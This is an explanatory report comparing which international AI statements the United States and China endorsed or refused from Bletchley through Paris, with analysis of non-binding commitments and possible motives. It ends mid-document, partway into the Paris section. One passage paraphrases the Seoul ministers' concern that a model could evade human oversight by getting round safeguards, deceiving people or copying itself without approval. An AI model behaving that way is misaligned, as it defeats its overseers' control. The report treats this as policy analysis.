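# Which AI statements the United States and China have signed or refused, and what their choices show

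## What does it mean for a government to sign or refuse an AI statement?

Since 2023 governments have negotiated many statements on artificial intelligence at global AI summits, in the United Nations General Assembly, at conferences on military AI and in meetings between national leaders. The United States and China, which have the two strongest AI industries, backed some of these statements together and split on others, and a few went ahead without either of them. Nearly all of the statements are non-binding, meaning they record political intentions but create no duty under international law.

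A government that backs an AI statement usually lets its name appear on a list of supporters, so "endorsed" is more accurate than "signed", the word news reports usually use.

### What a non-binding text commits a government to

A treaty binds a state because the state meant to take on a legal duty. US federal rules (reproduced in the eCFR, the online code of regulations) apply that test. They count an undertaking as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, "and not merely of political or personal effect". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working towards a similar test. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee that the participants' intention determines whether a document is binding, whatever its title, and that a sentence disclaiming legal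 force is normally enough to show that it is not.

Drafters show whether they intend a text to be binding through their choice of verbs. The US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice* reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts and objects even to the phrase "non-binding agreement". AI statements follow this convention. In the Bletchley Declaration, from the first global AI summit in 2023, governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, in the version on Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, calls nearly every initiative it mentions "voluntary".

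A government that breaks a non-binding statement risks its reputation. Such a text may carry "significant moral or political weight", according to the US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, which the State Department wrote for its own negotiators. Other governments and critics at home can quote the words back, but no court will enforce them. A US president can join a non-binding text without approval from Congress, although the State Department must afterwards send Congress the ones likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The next president can drop the commitment about as easily, which matters here because the presidency changed parties during the period this report covers.

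### From a recorded vote to a remark on television

The most formal act in this record is a recorded vote at the United Nations, which publishes each state's yes, no or abstention. In November 2025, for example, a General Assembly committee adopted a text on digital technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) gives each country's vote. The states that sponsor a draft control its wording until it comes up for decision, when other members can propose amendments. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a state that votes yes and then does the opposite breaks no law, but rivals can cite the dated record of its vote. Many resolutions return every year with small changes, so a government that switches sides must do so publicly.

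The Assembly adopts most texts by consensus, without a vote, which requires only that no state formally objects. This gives every delegation something close to a veto, so it can agree not to object in exchange for changes in the wording. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly takes decisions, notes that a government with considerable objections may go along because most of the others want the text. Consensus is therefore weak evidence of what any one government wants, and a government that later ignores the resolution can say that it merely chose not to block it.

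A state co-sponsors a draft resolution by signing a form that lists it as a backer before adoption. An official reads the co-sponsors' names aloud before the decision, and the list closes once the resolution passes. Co-sponsorship has less formal weight than adoption, but because it is voluntary, it reveals more about a state's preferences and makes the text awkward to disown later. The co-sponsors own the draft together, though in practice the main sponsor leads the drafting. The White House (2024) noted in its account of the November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima that the United States and China had each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution.

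The host government of an AI summit leads the drafting of the statement, negotiates it with other governments in the weeks before, and keeps the list of endorsers. By the time ministers arrive, they can mostly just accept or reject the text. A government that later breaks a promise in the statement faces few consequences, because the wording is usually loose enough to make a breach hard to prove and dozens of other governments share any embarrassment. Hosts sometimes publish a second document under their own name, as Britain did with *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The other governments are not responsible for a chair's summary, so it is not evidence of what the United States or China accepted.

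A joint statement between two governments is less formal than anything at the United Nations, but it may well be harder to abandon. Both sides approve every word, so neither can claim the other invented a passage, and with only two parties, everyone knows who broke the promise and to whom. That also makes joint statements hard to get. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping finished their Washington talks in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement.

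More often, each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, known as a readout, and chooses what to include and how to phrase it without needing the other's approval. The 2024 Lima statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons appears in a White House readout. A point that appears in both governments' readouts in nearly the same words is almost as firm as one in a joint statement. If only one government includes it, the other has made no commitment and risks nothing by acting otherwise.

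The loosest form of AI statement is an official's spoken account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television network CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version covers a great deal of military activity that the second does not. Because Bessent alone chose the words, either government could later act against them and say that he had spoken loosely.

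The same commitment can move up this scale within days, so the date of a report matters as well as the form of the agreement behind it. On the morning of September 21, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York the day before, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By Saturday of that week, both governments were announcing an incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

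### Signatures, lists and counts

Governments seldom physically sign AI summit texts. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has no signature block and ends with a list headed "The countries represented were". The European Union endorsed the statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit four days before the summit opened. Member states approved it by written procedure, which the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records as completed on February 6. Italy attached a note reserving its position on one of the initiatives in the text. Governments also use the word "sign" loosely. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has "signs" in the title but "agreed to" in the body.

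Even a real signature would not change the legal position. In 1975 leaders and senior representatives of thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, a sixty-page accord on European security, and declared their determination to act on it. It remains the standard example of a text that nobody meant to be legally binding, and *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* starts from it to ask what such promises are worth.

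Governments can endorse a statement after a summit ends, because endorsing it only requires adding a name. Those that join late accept a finished text that they may have had no part in negotiating. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after it was issued. The New Delhi declaration came out a day later than expected, with both the United States and China on it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It then had 88 endorsers. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

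Counts also differ because reporters count different things. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's technology minister broke the original 88 down into 86 countries and two organisations, while The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives 81 in its headline and 88 in its text. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries, China Daily (2025) gives 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. Late additions probably explain part of the gap. None of these differences affects whether the United States or China was on the list.

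### Ways to be absent

A missing name can mean four quite different things, and headlines tend to run them together.

A government can refuse a text by making it known that it considered the wording and would not accept it. The United States and Britain both did this in Paris, and Britain's spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little of practical use. A missing signature is most informative when the government gives reasons for refusing, though the stated reasons may not be its only ones.

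Governments also often attend a summit but quietly don't endorse its statement. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, and roughly thirty were missing from the first list of endorsers. Some presumably objected to the text. Three joined within days, which suggests that others may not have finished their internal approvals in time. China attended the ministerial session of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and did not endorse its statement. Without an official explanation, outsiders have to infer its motive.

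A government may also be absent from a statement because the host never invited it, in which case its absence reflects the host's choice. If Britain had left China out of the Bletchley summit, the declaration would have lacked China's endorsement, but nobody could have inferred Beijing's view of AI from that.

Finally, a government may be absent from a statement because it does not belong to the group that issued it. China is not a member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies that published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The United States is not a member of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and issued its own AI statement in 2025. Neither country had the chance to join the other group's text, so neither rejected it.

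All four possible outcomes have occurred among the texts that both governments could join. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement and China did not, while the reverse happened with the Paris statement. Neither endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain.

### Who speaks for each government

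The main divide on the American side is between administrations. Joe Biden was president until January 20, 2025, and Donald Trump has been president since. The Bletchley, Seoul and Lima meetings took place under Biden, while Paris, New Delhi and the 2026 meetings with Xi took place under Trump. A change in the American position between 2024 and 2025 may therefore reflect an election more than any new judgement about AI. The State Department handles most UN texts under either president, but in 2026 the Treasury, under Bessent, took the lead in AI talks with Beijing. The Trump administration has also started calling the technology "super intelligence", so American accounts from late 2026 may not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

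China has had one leader throughout, and several bodies speak abroad on his behalf. The Foreign Ministry represents China at the United Nations and publishes the readouts of leaders' meetings. The Ministry of Science and Technology sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley. Xi sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris as his special representative. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, runs the economic talks with Bessent in which AI came up in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the fullest official account of what Beijing wants from international AI rules. State media such as Xinhua and China Daily relay official positions, but their own commentary does not commit the government.

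### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, the use of nuclear weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Most of what governments write about AI instead concerns biased decisions in hiring or lending, lost jobs, poor countries' access to computing power, and false or harmful content. Several of these problems already affect far more people than any AI catastrophe has, but a government can care about all of them while giving little thought to catastrophic risk.

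The Bletchley Declaration deals with two groups of concerns in separate paragraphs. The first paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The second covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In it, the governments acknowledge a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether from deliberate misuse or by accident, and say they are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about access, skills, growth and energy use, and its passage on secure and trusted AI names no large-scale harm. The United States and China endorsed both texts, but only their endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration is direct evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

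Nearly every AI statement uses the word "safe", often alongside "secure" and "trustworthy", but it can refer to a faulty medical device as easily as to a system that escapes human control. Whether a text fits the definition therefore depends on the harm it names. Human control over the use of nuclear weapons clearly fits. A general principle that humans should take part in military decisions is harder to place, since a military error can kill one person or start a war. Cyberattacks also vary in scale, so they fit only when a text connects them to damage on a very large scale.

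## What did both sign at Bletchley, and why did China not sign in Seoul?

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. On the opening day, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. The United States endorsed every text that governments issued there, while China sent officials but endorsed none of the texts.

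### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The declaration, as published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, whose capabilities could do comparable harm. It sets no threshold for computing power or test scores. Taken literally, "today" means November 2023, and many ordinary models have since surpassed the best models of that time, so it is more sensible to assume the standard rises with the technology. Under either reading, nobody could use the text to settle whether a particular American or Chinese model is covered.

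The governments say the danger may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what people want from it. The governments never use the phrase "loss of control", but the passage plainly describes it in milder words. They add that what these models can do is hard to predict because people do not fully understand it. They mention cybersecurity and biotechnology, as well as disinformation, a risk that frontier systems may amplify.

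Only one sentence of the Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophe. It attributes the potential for serious or even catastrophic harm only to the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. It gives no probability, date or scenario, and does not mention mass deaths, nuclear weapons or human extinction. A government could endorse the sentence while thinking such harm very unlikely, but hardly while dismissing the idea altogether.

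The governments made modest promises. They would identify shared frontier AI risks and study them together, and each would build its own risk-based policies. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify their promises five times, and two other clauses allow for national circumstances and legal systems.

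The declaration's wording on developers is firmer. Companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. The governments encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and limit dangerous capabilities. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a call on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. That overstates the commitment, since the declaration doesn't name anyone to receive the models.

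Some passages have nothing to do with frontier risk and probably made the text easier for Beijing to accept. In them, the governments welcome policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity and say they want to narrow the digital divide, both causes the Chinese delegation pressed at the summit. China endorsed the sentence about catastrophe along with the rest of the text, but that doesn't prove it signed because of that sentence.

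### Why Britain invited China, and who objected

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his ministers argued that frontier risks cross borders and that China was one of the countries building frontier AI. In an answer to an MP that October, recorded in the UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister said that misuse of frontier AI could lead to biological attacks or cyberattacks, and that Britain could not protect its public from such risks while shutting out a leading AI nation. Sunak acknowledged in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that some people wanted China excluded, but said a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that a world with a Chinese way of ensuring safety and another way for everyone else "would not be safe".

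Much of the opposition came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation and predicted that China would not keep to anything agreed at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that the government's stance on China smelt of appeasement, The Independent reported. The timing was also awkward, because the foreign secretary confirmed the invitation a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation, HuffPost UK reported.

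The Chinese side also complained that Britain might not let China participate fully. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), a September editorial in the state-run China Daily, made that complaint in its headline. China took full part in the first day of the summit and only partial part in the second, where the extent of its role is unclear.

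### What the two delegations said

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening plenary and called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of AI risk. "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," he said, according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) from RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. His delegation also promoted Xi's two-week-old Global AI Governance Initiative, which included calls for more say for developing countries and an international mechanism open to every state, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported.

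Two of Wu's points were aimed, fairly clearly, at Washington. He defended the open release of AI models, which some Western officials had begun to see as a safety problem, and said that every nation has the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, took the second point as a reference to American export controls on advanced chips, which the United States had tightened on October 17. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quote him warning against reading the summit as a sign of improved relations, because the United States had in his view declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative countered that hostility did not rule out cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union had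 worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations.

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the stage with Wu and drew on the same history. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said that superpowers had built global "mechanisms of assurance" in the nuclear age, and that AI was harder because it involved every nation and private companies too. She said the danger of advanced AI came from misuse and from systems that may not work as intended, the same two causes the declaration gives. She also announced an American AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models and setting standards. She acknowledged that the rivalry would continue, telling the summit that "we will compete as nations" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

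Vice President Kamala Harris spoke the same day at the US embassy in London and gave the most explicit statement of catastrophic risk by either government that week. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and help make bioweapons that endanger millions of lives. But she spent about as long arguing that the word "existential" also fits smaller harms, such as a pensioner losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals. Wu named no particular disaster in the remarks reported by RTHK and Xinhua. His insistence on human control matches the declaration's concern about control, though it could apply to systems much less capable than frontier models.

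### The second day and the testing plan

On November 2 Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called like-minded governments, and the United States sent Harris. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, counted 22 other people in the group photograph with her, including the leaders of several AI companies. Wu was not in the photograph, and Britain left China off its list of participants, but the Chinese science ministry told Reuters the next day that he had attended. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) suggests several reasons for the omission. Britain may have wanted a united front, and Wu was junior to the others attending. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said publicly that China might not belong in some sessions.

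That meeting produced a plan for testing new AI models, which the United States joined and China did not, their first split at these summits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Ten AI companies also joined, none of them Chinese. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. The tests were to look for capabilities that threaten national security and public safety. Governments would share results where they safely could and work towards common methods and standards.

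It is unclear whether China turned this plan down or never had the chance to join. The science ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it, and referred questions about the meeting to the British government, which would not discuss individual countries. The plan's wording suggests that membership was restricted, since governments were to work with others that had "aligned interests". Wu's presence in the room is only weak evidence that China could have joined, because a guest may sit through a discussion of a plan without being invited to join it.

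China did join the other project announced that day. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), all the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support an independent scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. On the first day, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had chaired a roundtable on unpredictable leaps in AI capability. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes him as proposing that every country have a safety institute and that the institutes work together. So within two days China had backed shared research into frontier risks but stayed outside an arrangement for governments to examine actual models.

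### Who endorsed what in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 21 and 22, 2024, repeated this two-level format. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of national leaders on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. CSIS noted that the hosts used the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Each session produced its own text, and the texts' similar names have caused much confusion.

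The leaders' text from Seoul, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), was endorsed by the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the Bletchley testing plan. They also endorsed an annex on cooperation between their safety institutes, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which acknowledges the testing plan as the starting point. The leaders' meeting in Seoul was in effect a second gathering of the group that had met at Bletchley on November 2. China was not invited, so it had no opportunity to endorse or refuse.

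On May 22, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued the text that China could have joined, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its opening paragraph lists the ministers of 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union. Three countries from the original Bletchley list (China, Brazil and Ireland) are missing, and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

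| Text | Date | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 1, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Support for the "State of the Science" report | November 2, 2023 | All countries represented at Bletchley | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing plan | November 2, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 21, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No, not invited |
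| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 22, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No, though present |

The official list shows that the Chinese government did not sign in Seoul, and reports from the time agree. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that Chinese officials attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, and The Independent likewise reported that China took part in the talks without signing. At least one account, by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, gets this wrong by reporting that Chinese representatives, as well as China-based companies, signed "ministerial and business statements" at the events. The 2024 REAIM summit can also cause confusion because it was also held in Seoul, that September. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is about that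 summit.

### From "catastrophic" harm to "severe" risks

The ministers' statement is less dramatic than the Bletchley Declaration and much more exact. The ministers write of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, and describe two capabilities that could create such a risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, who want to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

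In Seoul, ministers expanded Bletchley's brief mention of "issues of control" into a list of behaviours that a laboratory could in principle test for. They also considered a model's "propensity" to escape oversight, meaning whether it tends to do so as well as whether it can. On weapons, they narrowed the concern from biotechnology as a whole to a particular kind of user, which leaves out states' own weapons programmes. Their severe risks no longer include cyberattacks, one of the two main worries at Bletchley.

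The larger novelty is the plan to set thresholds, which the Bletchley Declaration does not include. The ministers planned to identify which capabilities could pose severe risks, and then the level at which a model's risk would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Once a threshold exists, outsiders can ask whether a company's model has crossed it and what the company's government did in response, which is much harder to do when a statement expresses only a general worry about catastrophe.

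The statement also gives governments a larger role. Ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks at home and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models. Their safety institutes, or similar bodies, would share evaluation data and draw up testing guidelines together. The frameworks are for "commercially or publicly available" models, so they seem to leave out military systems and models that a company keeps to itself. The passage on outside evaluation is broader and applies to any frontier model developed in the ministers' countries that could pose severe risks.

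None of this was binding, and the ministers hedged a lot, calling the thresholds an "ambition" and saying the institutes would share data "as appropriate". It was also close to existing US policy. The United States already had a safety institute, and Harris had said in London that developers would have to give the US government their safety test results. The ministers' section on safety opens with the need to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks", the phrase Harris had used six months earlier.

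### Why China stayed out of the ministers' statement

No official Chinese explanation has surfaced, so outsiders' theories have to be checked against the texts and the lists of signatories. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the Seoul list, and Ireland is unlikely to have objected much to a text that the European Union endorsed. Some absences are probably due to scheduling or paperwork. China's could conceivably be one of them, though China sent officials to the meeting, so they had at least been shown the text.

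China did not sign the Seoul Declaration because it was shut out, which is well documented. Exclusion alone does not explain why China did not sign the ministers' statement, because it was invited to the ministers' meeting and attended. There is some evidence that others wrote the text before China arrived, because the ministers took their three themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity from the leaders' session, which had met the day before without China. But reports of China's part in the talks don't establish whether its officials saw drafts or asked for changes, and the idea that Beijing stayed out because it resented the process is a guess.

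The wording of the Seoul ministers' statement gives little support to the theory that China didn't sign because of its language on values. People who cite that language often have in mind the promise to "protect and promote democratic values", which is in the leaders' declaration that China was never asked to endorse. The ministers wrote only of fostering "our shared values and mutual trust", in a paragraph about spreading the benefits of AI. Beijing may have disliked the word "our", but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda accepted the phrase, so it is a poor test of democratic credentials. The statement's references to human rights can't have made signing impossible for China either, since the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, has them too. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative appeals to common values of all humanity, including democracy and freedom, as the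 Chinese text in the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) shows.

South Korea's alliance with the United States explains even less. Britain is also an American ally, and China endorsed the main text at Bletchley, which Britain hosted alone. An allied host therefore cannot by itself explain why China did not sign in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted. Relations between Beijing and Seoul may have played some part in the decision, but showing that would require evidence from outside the summit.

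There is better evidence that China generally prefers to work through the United Nations. At Bletchley its delegation had asked for a mechanism with universal participation, which a summit by invitation can't provide. On July 1, 2024, less than six weeks after Seoul, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, lists that resolution and the Bletchley signature side by side as proof of China's engagement, so she evidently saw no conflict between them. But this preference is a weak explanation for China's decision not to sign in Seoul, because it was just as strong in November 2023, when China endorsed the Bletchley text. Nor was South Korea hostile to a UN role, since its science minister had called at Bletchley for an international AI organisation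 under the United Nations, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. With its own resolution coming up, Beijing may have felt less need for a summit statement, but nothing in the record connects the resolution to the decision in Seoul.

The best explanation for China not signing in Seoul is that the text asked for more than the Bletchley one, mostly on thresholds, outside evaluation and the exchange of testing data. China had also stayed out of the Bletchley testing plan, so both times it was missing from the text on examining models in practice. Its motive is still an inference. Beijing may have been unwilling to let foreigners help decide when a Chinese model is too dangerous, or it may have thought that a system built around the safety institutes of the United States and its partners would never treat China as an equal. Wu had called for a testing system in his speech at Bletchley,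 which is evidence against China opposing testing as such. If Beijing did object in Seoul, it was more likely to the partners and the terms.

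## Why did the US refuse the Paris statement that China signed?

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. By the time it opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, Donald Trump had been president for three weeks and the French hosts had changed the agenda. They named it the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India and steered it towards investment, adoption and access. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. On the second day China endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the United States and Britain refused to. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued in November 2026, is a different text.)

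### What the statement contains

In the first of the statement's six numbered paragraphs, the participants call the rapid development of AI a "major paradigm shift" and tie their work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and the environment. They favour open AI models, as far as each country's rules permit, and accept that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies". A footnote to the title limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The statement arguably still covers a civilian chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

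The Paris statement uses some of the vocabulary of workplace diversity programmes but contains little of their substance. It mostly uses "inclusive" to mean that companies, researchers and campaign groups should have a say in AI governance alongside governments, and that poorer countries should get help building their own AI. It uses "diversity" twice, once about the "AI ecosystem" and once about languages. It mentions gender equality once, in a long list of subjects for "global reflection".

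The participants go on to affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, while "avoiding market concentration"
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation, to coordinate governance

The statement's practical steps are small. Nine countries, not including the United States or China, founded a platform for public interest AI. The participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories on jobs. The clause on market concentration names no company and proposes no remedy, but it applied mostly to American companies because they were the biggest in AI.

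The participants acknowledge existing work on global governance by the UN, the European Union, the G7 and others. They reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Governments had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. The statement does not create a regulator or give anyone power over a company.

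The statement has three sentences on safety. The participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the spread of false or misleading content). The word "risk" appears nowhere else. The text contains nothing on frontier AI, loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks or the thresholds planned in Seoul. The last paragraph lists coming events, including the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai.

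### 58, 61 or 64 signatories

The French presidency's first list numbers 58 countries, but Estonia appears twice, so there are only 57. The list also includes 15 other bodies, ranging from UNESCO to the AI company Hugging Face. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that removes the duplicate Estonia and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

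The higher figures probably include late additions. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two unions, for a total of 63. CSIS also gives 61, but counts countries and regional blocs together, which looks like a mistake. HCAMag's total of 64 includes both unions, which implies 62 countries. Every version of the list includes China but not the United States.

### What Washington said and what others inferred

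The US government gave no official reason for refusing. Reuters reported on the day that the government had not immediately explained its decision, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) found no official explanation two days later, and the Law Gazette wrote that the government had declined to give its reasons. The remaining evidence is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave to the summit on February 11. He speaks for about fifteen minutes in the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), but never mentions the statement, so any link between the speech and the refusal is an inference.

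Vance made four points: American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and not become a tool of censorship; and the administration would pursue a "pro-worker" path, with AI making people more productive rather than replacing them. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against partnering with "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap, subsidised technology, an obvious reference to China.

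Much of what Vance said is compatible with the statement. He wanted AI to benefit workers, and he distrusted large incumbents about as much as critics of market concentration do. He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. The clearest conflict is over the clause on information integrity, the only risk the statement names. Vance regarded that risk largely as a pretext for censorship. He mocked the policing of "so-called misinformation" and said adults should be free to read opinions that a government dislikes. It is not known whether the clause contributed to the refusal.

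Reporters and analysts have offered more specific explanations. The best-sourced is that the Americans were put off by the statement's language on multilateralism, the practice of governing through international bodies. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which appears to reproduce a Financial Times report, attributes this explanation to an official from a country that signed. It is the only explanation from someone present for the talks, though the official is unnamed and represented a government that took the opposite position. Later American policy is consistent with it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the "rejection of global governance" as one theme of the American delegation's remarks in New Delhi. But those remarks came a year later, and the United States endorsed the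 New Delhi declaration anyway.

Other accounts attribute the refusal to particular words in the statement. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a repost of a report in The Times, gives "inclusivity and sustainability" as the grounds. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions reports of concern over "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". This is plausible, given the administration's hostility to diversity programmes and climate policy. However, a week before the refusal, Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft and predicted that its focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would make an American signature unlikely. Some later reports may have repeated that prediction as an explanation. "Open" is the least convincing of these explanations, because Vance himself promised "openness and collaboration".

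One more US objection would matter more for catastrophic risk, if the report of it is right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was at the summit, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that The Times reported an American demand that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. The draft that Transformer obtained, dated January 30, did not mention existential risk either, and its wording is almost identical to the final version, so the US would have had to get the subject removed within ten days of Trump's inauguration. It seems more likely that the French left it out on their own, given what the French organisers were saying about catastrophic risk at the time.

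The best guess is therefore that the United States objected mainly to multilateralism, and likely also to the wording on inclusion and sustainability. None of the reported objections was that the text included too little about catastrophe.

### Britain's complaint

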